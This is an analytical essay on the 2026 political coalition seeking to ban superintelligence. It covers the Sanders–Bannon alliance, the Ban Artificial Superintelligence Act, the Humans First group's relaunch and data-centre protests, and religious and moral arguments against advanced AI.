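Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. Trump was due to meet Chinese president Xi Jinping the following week, and Sanders called on him to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders also challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that target candidates who want strict rules. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie".

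Bannon spoke next. Like Sanders, he attacked the power of the technology industry, saying that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But he wanted the United States to first "quarantine" its AI from the Chinese Communist Party, which would mean cutting off China's supply of American chips, and then turn to rules at home. He also thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and said, "This is going to have to be executive action."

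Bannon's plan would keep American technology from China, whose government Sanders wants as a partner in a ban. A president could in principle use chips as leverage in treaty talks, but Bannon presented the cut-off as protection from China, not as a bargaining tool. The declaration doesn't resolve this conflict, because none of its 33 principles mentions another country.

Both proposals also depended on Trump, who would have to negotiate the treaty or sign the order. He had just dismissed the apocalyptic warnings and argued that China would build superintelligence if America didn't build it first. Neither speaker was well placed to change his mind, because Sanders called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" in the same speech and Bannon had fallen out with him.

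### Agreement without shared reasons

Weingarten explained to Nguyen why such a coalition might work. Her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but joining with other unions, religious groups and allies from the opposing party could make them nervous. A Republican senator who expects most union activists to vote against him loses little by ignoring them, but he would find it harder to ignore evangelical pastors who made the same demand. A coalition may therefore gain more from a group that brings in a new kind of voter than from a larger group whose voters resemble those it already has.

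The coalition can work even if its members have different reasons, because a ban would bind AI companies whatever its supporters believed. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, by a conservative writer in The Blaze, appeals to the Constitution and individual sovereignty. As The Philadelphia Inquirer points out, these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

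The coalition members' reasons for supporting the declaration start to matter once someone has to write the law. The declaration proposes criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, but not for building superintelligence in breach of the ban. A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe is little use to people who expect it to kill everyone. The declaration also doesn't identify who would inspect the companies to check what they were building.

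The declaration also doesn't rank its principles, so members could disagree about what to give up in negotiations. Suppose Congress offered strict rules on children's chatbots in return for cancelling state laws on the most advanced systems. A parents' group might welcome a deal that a group worried about extinction would consider a disaster. In an interview for Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, Megan Garcia, who lost her son to suicide, ruled out accepting "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. Other campaigners may find a deal harder to refuse, especially if superintelligence was never their main concern.

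Weingarten's idea of progress is also far from a ban. She told Curi that she wanted politicians to make safety as important as innovation, and cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft to protect students' data as an example of a solution. A union can reasonably make such an agreement and still sign the declaration, but MIRI wants companies like Microsoft to stop developing frontier AI.

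### From signatures to legislation

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most direct attempt to turn the coalition's demand into law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on September 23. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

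This settles much of what the declaration leaves open, but some signatories might reject how it does so. They endorsed a ban that scientists and the public could eventually lift, whereas this one is permanent. The writer in The Blaze wants protection from any institution, "public or private", that seeks too much power, and might include a new federal department that could block products.

The bill also covers more than the Statement did. FLI described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it to include any system that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that definition already. Signatories who share the preamble's goal of useful AI tools under human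 control could end up backing a ban on some of those tools.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti reports that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On the day Sanders and Casar first announced their bill, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that their act would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely.

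Not all Democrats have followed Sanders either. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely presidential candidates were avoiding his call for a pause. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. The Assembly may have influenced her, but so might Coxon's resignation or the appeals from the companies' leaders, which came within the same few days.

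The coalition's documents have had some influence on legislation. An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law, cites the October Statement. Five days after releasing the declaration, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. This is a practical step, but it does not address superintelligence.

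Much of the coalition's activity depends on one institute, FLI, which organised the Statement, the New Orleans meeting, the poll and the Assembly. As a charity, FLI can't endorse candidates, which leaves the signatories to campaign in elections separately. A newer body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations, and Aguirre is one of its founders. It plans to coordinate policy and campaign messages. It also plans to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", which is a different goal from stopping the most powerful ones.

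None of these arrangements gives the coalition a mass membership. Allen told the New Orleans participants that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement with money or media, and that a document could at most inspire one. If he is right, groups such as his would have to do the recruiting, since they can address one side of the coalition in familiar terms.

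## Humans First and the America First case for AI limits

Allen had already helped to start one such group, Humans First. Staff of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, set it up in January 2026, and at first it called itself nonpartisan. By the summer it was a conservative group led by a longtime Trump supporter, and it campaigned mainly against data centres. Each change gave conservatives a more familiar reason to join and shifted the group's focus further from extinction.

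### Two wings under one name

Allen was a concert rigger before he turned to writing about technology and joined Bannon's *War Room*. He mainly objects to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First". According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he never believed that AI would bring collective ruin. He thought the doomers' warnings might be exaggerated but were compelling enough to build a movement on.

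Some Republicans were already angry about a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Trump's 2025 budget bill included at one stage. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who realised that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children.

Allen says he began discussing a new organisation that summer with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS. In January, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to get started. People at CAIS also asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, to suggest a leader for the conservative half of Humans First, and he recommended Amy Kremer.

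Kremer had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the conservative revolt against Washington that began in 2009, and later chaired a group that ran the movement's national bus tours. She founded several organisations to support Trump. After he lost the 2020 election, she led a bus tour disputing the result and helped organise the rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, that preceded the attack on the Capitol. She did not take part in the attack. Steinhauser told Transformer that he chose her because she inspires people to act and is good with the media.

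Humans First launched publicly in March. Kremer led its right wing, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led its left. It held at least nine town halls that month, starting in Florida. There it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with chatbot companions. The speaker of the state house refused to hold a vote, and Kremer led a group to his office to demand one.

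The meeting in New York was different. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* put the audience in a Manhattan church at close to 75, and Spitfire News put it at more than 50. All three speakers had a background in left-wing organising, and the audience seemed to lean left too. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. The organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their largest investors.

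The organisers also suggested that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, and one man said he had become interested after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But when they asked who was concerned about mass surveillance, nearly everyone raised a hand.

Humans First was nonpartisan mainly as an organisation. It had conservatives speak in Florida and progressives speak in Manhattan, and few people in either audience heard speakers from the other side.

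### The relaunch under Kremer

Half an hour into the New York meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared an essay on X that attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruists. He called the group "a censorship power play". The post received more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

A month later Humans First announced it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the joint organisation had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different words and work in different ways. She also said that a movement's members have to trust its leaders, which is harder when they are officially tied to the other party.

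Transformer argues that the attacks played a significant part, because Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. The timing supports this, but Kremer's explanation is also plausible, because the two wings already worked quite separately.

Allen left because of the split. He wanted a movement that belonged to neither party, even if that proved to be a pipe dream. McCoy also left, after helping to turn the left wing into a separate organisation. By August that organisation had not announced a director, while Kremer's had hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns. Kremer's Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

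The message changed along with the staff. In the press release for the relaunch, Kremer said the people developing dangerous AI were "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" and silenced anyone who questioned the official account of COVID. Conservatives who already resent these companies can accept that argument without believing anything about superintelligence, but progressives mostly don't share the grievance and have little reason to accept it.

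Kremer's reasons for joining also have little to do with extinction. She told the Washington Examiner she was worried by stories of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults commit crimes or take their own lives. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, a summary of a Washington Post report, says she became involved after hearing about protests against data centres in 2024, which reminded her of the Tea Party. She may well have had both reasons.

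### The letter to Trump

In mid-May Humans First sent Trump a letter signed by more than 60 of his supporters. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. This is the closest the relaunched group has come to asking for what AI safety organisations want. The signatories compared such systems to nuclear technology and aviation, and said AI could already, or would soon, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

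A human enemy could carry out all three examples using AI that remained under human control. That focus probably suits the audience, since warnings about weapons of mass destruction did especially well with Trump voters in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The signatories also blamed "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public, which gave readers a culprit that extinction messages often lack.

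The demand is much weaker than the call for a ban on superintelligence that Bannon had signed seven months earlier. It would apply only when a company wanted to release a system it had built. Before releasing it, the company's staff could still use that system to build the next one.

Bannon was the best-known signatory. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Steinhauser and FLI's Jason Van Beek, who were not new to the cause.

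The same week, FLI published a poll of Republican voters. Fortune (2026) reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The stronger measure probably drew more support because that question was about models already described as a threat, whereas the testing question was about models in general.

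Trump did not do what the letter asked. Within days he backed off a planned executive order on AI after technology billionaires lobbied him. He signed a weaker one in June, and the think tank CEPA says his administration had by then dropped the idea of mandatory checks. Instead, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had agreed to early access before the letter became public. The order therefore added little to what those companies had already accepted.

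Kremer still claimed it as a win. She had a better case within ten days, when the administration began using export controls to restrict access to some models. CEPA calls this the real reversal of Trump's policy but attributes it to national security worries, so the letter may have had little to do with the change.

### From model testing to data centres

In June, Humans First announced a national day of protest against data centres. Kremer said in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) that the gap between elites and the Republican base was the same one that produced the Tea Party. She objected to the "unchecked and unwanted expansion" of data centres and to the dangerous AI systems that companies were building inside them. The rallies' website listed objections about secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise.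 All but national security would apply to many other large industrial buildings.

Humans First's page for the campaign, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, lists existential risk last among seven dangers of AI, after mass surveillance, job loss, harm to children, harm to "our values", economic disruption and national security.

The same page states that Humans First is "pro-innovation" and opposes a national moratorium on data centres. It defends each community's right to demand transparency, a fair deal and protection for local resources. This position is conservative because it leaves the decision to towns and states, and it avoids asking Trump's supporters to endorse a halt that Bernie Sanders has proposed. But it does little to limit AI. A company that one town turns away can build in another, and a town that gets a fair deal may welcome the data centre.

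The protests on July 18 covered far more of the country than the extinction groups' protests have. Humans First had announced 13 locations in June. On the day, *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reported plans for at least 125 and called the protests the first coordinated national effort against data centres. *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (The Daily Signal, 2026) gives the final count.

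Most of the crowds counted were small. A volunteer put the Atlanta protest at about a dozen people, and an organiser in Imperial County, California, said around 50 came in heat above 100°F. In Charles Town, West Virginia, a sceptical observer writing in the Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* counted 12 to 15. Reporters at Kenilworth, New Jersey, saw between 30 and just over 40. These four counts average slightly under 30, so if they were typical, 142 protests drew about 4,000 people.

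That is a rough guess based on four places, but it would be several times the attendance at PauseAI's largest rally. The protesters were also spread across 42 states, where they could pressure many more councils and members of Congress. But a politician can easily ignore a dozen people in a city the size of Atlanta.

In September the group sent out a "Data Center Revolt" bus, in the style of Kremer's Tea Party tours. Its stops included Lincoln, Illinois (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). A tour lets a small staff reach many towns, but the number of stops is poor evidence of support because the bus can stop in a town whether or not many people attend.

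### What the protesters at Kenilworth knew

Kenilworth is a town of about 8,500 people where CoreWeave is building a $1.8 billion data centre. Spitfire News reports that a local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, led the July protest. The group had been campaigning before Humans First arrived, and more than 100 members and neighbours had argued with the council at a meeting.

Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand because they feared that Humans First also stood for things such as white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. She had dismissed the warning. The other protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name.

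The data centre's opponents included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Alyssa Magnifico, a 22-year-old who leans left, found out about the project when noisy construction began about 200 feet from her house. Others complained about higher bills, falling property values and a council that would not listen. The opponents wanted to stop the project and recall the council members who had approved it.

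Humans First can count this as one of its 142 protests, but the people there had not really joined it. They were not obviously open to its America First policies, let alone to the fears that had led CAIS to create it. The local protesters benefited more than Humans First did, because the national day of protest brought journalists to their dispute. Spaziani had complained that many reporters ignored her group's requests for coverage.

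### Is Humans First astroturf?

The critics are right that Humans First came out of CAIS and began with a loan from it. CAIS had received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic. In August, Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she declined to say how large it was. The group did not answer a question about whether it had other funders.

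Kremer denies taking any money from Moskovitz and says she doesn't know who he is. She adds that he had not donated to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS by the time she joined. She could easily be right that she took none of his money, because CAIS may have made the loan with another donor's funds. Whether the groups had separated depends on what she means by separation. Humans First was a legal entity from January, but people at CAIS had asked Steinhauser who should lead the group's right wing, and the group still owed CAIS money months later.

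The evidence that the founders hid these origins is weaker. When reporters asked in March, organisers told both NBC News and Spitfire News that CAIS had incubated the group. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the essay that Sacks shared, criticises the website for leaving out the founders and referring to "everyday people". This is fair, since someone attending a town hall is much less likely than a reporter to ask who paid for it.

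Jordan Schachtel, who wrote the essay, also argues that effective altruists use "safety" as a cover for controlling what AI is allowed to say. If the government had to approve models, an official could block one for its politics. But the May letter asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design bioweapons, and Schachtel offers no evidence that Humans First wants to control political speech.

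Most of the accusers have a stake in the outcome. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, and Transformer places him among the "accelerationists", who want as few restrictions on AI as possible. Sacks is a technology investor, and Musk runs an AI company. Marc Andreessen, who called the group's use of a progressive fundraising platform "concerning", helps fund a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. Nathan Leamer, who runs that super PAC's advocacy arm, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Transformer has an interest on the other side, and discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

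The accusers' interests don't make their accusations false, but some of the accusations are careless. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory said that photographs of protesters were AI-generated, apparently wrongly. *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien's June article in the conservative Daily Wire, cites NBC's account of the group's left-wing organisers and says that the group had retreated from "America First" to calling itself nonpartisan. In fact, it had gone from nonpartisan to "America First", and NBC's description dates from March, a month before the relaunch. The fundraising platform, which the conservative Capital Research Center spotted in the website's privacy policy, may also have been left over from before the relaunch.

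On this evidence, it is generous to call the origins of Humans First "grassroots", but its critics are wrong to treat the anger it found as fake, because people in Kenilworth disliked the noise without any persuasion from CAIS.

### What the conservative label bought

Kremer's record gives her access that CAIS could hardly have had on its own. Pastors and Trump loyalists signed her letter, Fox News Radio interviewed her, and she has met lawmakers in Washington. She can also make the case for rules in language conservatives enjoy. According to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, she said that a ham sandwich from a street corner is more regulated than AI.

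The group lost its left wing and Allen over the relaunch, and some progressives became wary of protesting under its name. The relaunch also didn't stop the attacks from the right. Five days after the July protests, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) repeated the charge that Sacks had spread in March. In August, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, and a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all".

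Critics such as Sacks and Andreessen object to strict rules on AI, and would have a reason to attack Humans First whoever led it. Free-market conservatives also dislike the class resentment in Kremer's speeches. The protests gave both groups more to criticise, because data centres also anger people on the left, and liberals with anti-Trump signs came to some of the July events. Humans First's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had always grown by converting people into Republican voters. That may reassure Republicans, but progressives at the next protest might reasonably wonder whether the group is trying to convert them too.

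Kremer's loyalty to Trump also limits whom she can blame. He supports data centres, and in September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax". She has said that the issue is "really not about President Trump" and that lawmakers should do their jobs, although only the president could have signed the order her letter requested. She says she wants the United States to win the AI race, but safely and with input from everyday Americans (Toldi, 2026, *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I*).

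Her group's "America First AI Policy" followed in October. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) names its two headline measures. Trump's supporters can back both without criticising him for siding with American AI companies. But export controls and visa restrictions mainly limit what foreigners can buy and who can enter the country, and neither would forbid an American company from building superintelligence.

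## Religious and moral arguments against superintelligence

Kremer's America First policy would leave American companies free to build superintelligence. Some religious conservatives object to anyone building it, even safely, because they believe it would usurp God's place or make human work and love pointless. This objection supports a permanent ban better than fear of extinction does. But the Vatican and the main evangelical bodies have mostly asked for ethical rules, and pollsters have hardly asked churchgoers about superintelligence.

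### Miller's talk to national conservatives

In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many staff from the Trump administration. Miller called superintelligence a "false god" that would ruin five things conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

Miller discussed extinction first, but only briefly. Many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it, he said, because they found it too speculative or too distant. So he spent most of the talk on the future that AI companies hope for, in which AI tutors teach children the values of secular Silicon Valley, machines do every job and people fall in love with software. A listener who thinks AI will never kill anyone can still accept his other four points.

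He tailored those points to his audience. He said superintelligent systems would be like immigrants who take American jobs, never assimilate and multiply without limit. That comparison may persuade people who want less immigration, but it would repel many of the progressives who also want superintelligence banned.

Miller ended by calling for an immediate worldwide shutdown and a campaign to stigmatise anyone trying to build superintelligence. He wanted people to treat its developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Press coverage described this as a call for a literal holy war on AI developers, but that phrase is not in the text Miller published. His target was also narrower than AI developers in general, and he advises a company that uses AI to match people who want to marry.

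A few hours later, Miller spoke from the audience to challenge Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, who had just compared technology founders to America's Founding Fathers. Miller replied that the AI industry was mostly globalist, secular and liberal, and that it explicitly wanted mass unemployment. In his talk, he had said the companies planned to automate all human labour and have the government support everyone with welfare payments.

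Miller judged the talk "pretty successful", citing good questions and interest from conservative media. He wrote that conversations at the conference had taught him which arguments work on conservatives and Christians, but did not say which. People who choose to attend a session called "AI and the American Soul" are probably already suspicious of AI, so their reaction is weak evidence of how other conservatives would respond.

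### Taking God's place

Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy advocate who spoke at the same conference, quoted the serpent's promise to Eve in Genesis that eating the forbidden fruit would make her like a god. Bovard argued that transhumanism repeats one of humanity's oldest errors. Miller made a similar argument about superintelligence, saying that AI developers had replaced religion with faith in an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, which some of them call the "sand-god" because chips come from sand. Such a machine might be as powerful as a god but could offer no real love, mercy or salvation. On this view, trying to build it is wrong even if engineers could make it safe.

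Steve Bannon told Blaze Media that the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and that "now this is man doing it". Joe Allen told Salon that Bannon probably means it much more literally than Allen would when he calls transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit. Believers can also take Bannon's line about "summoning the demon" literally, while everyone else can take it as a metaphor. The line has a secular origin, since Elon Musk used it in a 2014 interview.

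Allen's argument concerns the body as much as God. In his 2023 book *Dark Aeon*, he describes transhumanism as a merger of people with machines that began with smartphones and would continue with computers wired into the brain. To a Christian who believes that God made the human body and then took one on himself, treating the body as outdated hardware shows contempt for creation. Bovard compares attempts to perfect people through technology to eugenics. She says Christianity already has a solution to man's fallen nature in the crucifixion.

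The objection to transhumanism is an argument against superintelligence only if the two are linked. Often they are, because some of the people building advanced AI also hope to live forever or merge with it. But a company could build superintelligence without wanting to alter human bodies, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop brain implants.

Some Christians also find the talk of demons silly. Jon Stokes, who wrote the Blaze Media article and co-founded an AI company, believes in supernatural evil but not in superintelligence. He compares the rhetoric to boys scaring each other with ghost stories around a campfire. But he accepts that a chatbot can lead its users into something he would call demonic, because developers train it on the worst of human writing as well as the best.

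### Work, love and human dignity

Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, bases his view of AI on the belief that God made humans in his image. Kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god to justify their power. Kim (2026) points out in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* that Genesis gives that status to everyone, including slaves. If human worth comes from God rather than from ability, a machine that outperforms people at every task does not rank above them.

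The same belief makes it harder to argue that losing work to machines destroys human dignity. Miller predicted that "the dignity of human work would die" and that every child would become an economic ward of the state. But Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), drafted by Southern Baptist leaders, holds that human value "does not come from the things we do or contribute". On this view, a worker who loses her job to software keeps all of her dignity. A Christian can still argue that work is good for people and that families suffer without it, but that is an argument about harm, which generous payments might partly address.

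The objection to AI replacing love is harder to resolve with compensation. Miller expects that young people used to an AI partner that shares their every interest and never tires of them would find no human worth marrying. The Southern Baptists insist that machines must not take over counselling or personal discipleship, because caring for someone requires a person.

Bovard distinguishes between AI as a tool that helps people and AI as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. She welcomes AI in healthcare and transport, and told the conference that conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch". A ban on superintelligence would not separate the two kinds of AI she describes. An AI girlfriend running on today's technology is already a substitute, while a far more capable system that helped doctors cure cancer might count as a tool.

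### Gambling with other people's lives

People don't need to be religious to object to AI companies risking everyone's lives. Miller compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole species, with experts disagreeing only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. In a six-chamber revolver, that would put the chance of extinction between 17% and 83%. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI scientists was 5%, equivalent to one round in 20 chambers.

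Miller also told the audience that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think extinction is. When a reader challenged this online, he narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and safety. The reader replied that people who already fear extinction are more likely to study the arguments for it, so their greater fear does not show that learning more causes the fear.

The moral argument is that nobody has the right to stake strangers' lives on a private bet, however good the bet looks. But drivers put strangers at some risk without asking them, and few people think driving is wrong. A rule against imposing any risk would also forbid most medicine and industry. And if advanced AI would cure diseases, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

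A more defensible version of the argument is about consent and scale. The public accepts traffic deaths under laws it can change, most people who bear the risk also benefit from roads, and survivors can claim compensation. No public has voted on superintelligence, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. This version allows a very small risk if the people exposed to it agree, which is close to the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

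### What church leaders have asked for

Pope Leo XIV has taken a more moderate position than either Bannon or Miller. On September 28, 2026, on a flight back from France, he told reporters he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*). He had discussed an AI pause long before industry leaders took up the idea that month (Wysocki, 2026, *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*). At the end of October, he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, 2026, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*). He was calling for somebody to enforce rules, which leaves open whether those rules should forbid superintelligence.

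American evangelical leaders have been warmer towards the technology. The Christian Post reports that about a dozen of them wrote to Trump, expressing optimism about AI but warning of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that no one knows how to control". Johnnie Moore, who signed the letter, joined Kim and other Christian and Jewish leaders in Rome on October 23, 2025, to sign a statement that AI must stay under human control (Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Their statement, signed the day after the Statement on Superintelligence came out, sets out five principles instead of a ban: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. Kim has since written that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake".

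His association, the National Association of Evangelicals, has lobbied for similarly practical measures. It urged Congress to reject the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate did by 99 votes to 1, and has asked for chatbots that do not encourage self-harm or addiction. It has at least heard the case for going further from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whom it interviewed on its podcast.

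The Southern Baptists' statement, published in June 2026, is mainly advice for ministers. It covers plagiarised sermons and the privacy of church members, and urges Christians neither to embrace AI uncritically nor to reject it naively. The drafters also affirm that God controls the development of AI and that nothing people create will surprise him. A Christian who believes this might still support strict rules, since the drafters hold people responsible for what they build. But someone who trusts that God governs how history ends has reason to doubt that a company could accidentally cause human extinction.

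Several religious groups did sign the Pro-Human Declaration, but the larger bodies' own documents ask for less than its ban on superintelligence.

### What is known about churchgoers

Leaders' statements are poor evidence of what their members think. Allen told Salon that "significant numbers" of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims are very apprehensive about AI, but this was his impression rather than a count.

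In a 2026 Lifeway Research study of American Protestants, reported in The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026), 61% of churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not and 11% were unsure. Slightly more pastors were using or trying AI (10% regularly, 32% experimenting) than staying away from it (18% deliberately avoiding it, 20% ignoring it).

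The churchgoers' answer could reflect worry about a computer-written sermon as easily as worry about a false god. The study also covered only Protestants, so it cannot show whether religious people are more opposed to advanced AI than everyone else. A pollster could find out cheaply by asking a national sample about a ban on superintelligence and comparing the answers of people who attend services weekly with those of people who never attend.

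### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of Palantir, has used Christian prophecy against people who want to restrict AI. In a leaked recording of a September 2025 lecture in San Francisco, he said that the Antichrist of this century "is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". SpaceDaily quotes him giving "someone like Greta or Eliezer" as examples, meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

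In the New Testament, people promise "peace and safety" just before sudden destruction. Thiel reasons that the Antichrist will win power by making that promise, and will use fear of catastrophe to justify a world government under which progress stops. He sees AI as the main hope of escaping stagnation, so he expects the Antichrist to try to restrain it.

Thiel put a milder version of the argument in print in July 2026, in an essay written with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that the essay now casts climate activists and AI safety researchers as "legionnaires", who are naive rather than evil and unknowingly build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg also cites reports that Thiel has extended the argument to Pope Leo because the pope is open to AI regulation.

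Thiel's concern about power deserves an answer, because a worldwide halt would need inspectors with authority in every country that can build advanced AI, and a government that controlled them could abuse that authority. But his conclusion doesn't follow. Even if the Antichrist will promise safety, most people who promise safety are not working for him. Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research, not all science. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel has invested in companies that strict rules would restrain, though that alone doesn't make his argument wrong.

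Many Christians have rejected Thiel's theology. When he repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, the Catholic universities first linked to them denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The Vatican's newspaper called him "an agent of chaos". *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), published by the conservative Washington Stand, disagrees with Thiel on some points but declines to side with the protesters outside. Yudkowsky, an atheist, replied that authorities in several denominations did not consider the argument compatible with conventional Christian belief (Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*). Bovard told Blaze Media she did not want Thiel leading her coalition because "he doesn't share my values".

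Lichtenberg mainly objects that the argument closes the debate, since nobody can negotiate in good faith with agents of the Antichrist. Miller's talk of apostates has the same effect on the other side.

### When compromise feels like betrayal

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for ordinary goods such as money. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the child.

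Linda Skitka and Christopher Bauman found in 2008 that Americans with strong moral convictions about presidential candidates were more likely to vote, even after allowing for party loyalty. Similar conviction about superintelligence would help a cause that few voters treat as a priority, but it could also make compromise harder. In 2017 the political scientist Timothy Ryan showed that people who see an issue in moral terms are more likely to oppose compromise on it and to punish politicians who compromise.

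Offering such people money can backfire. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues presented Israeli settlers and Palestinians with hypothetical peace deals. Among those who considered the disputed issue sacred, adding a material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both.

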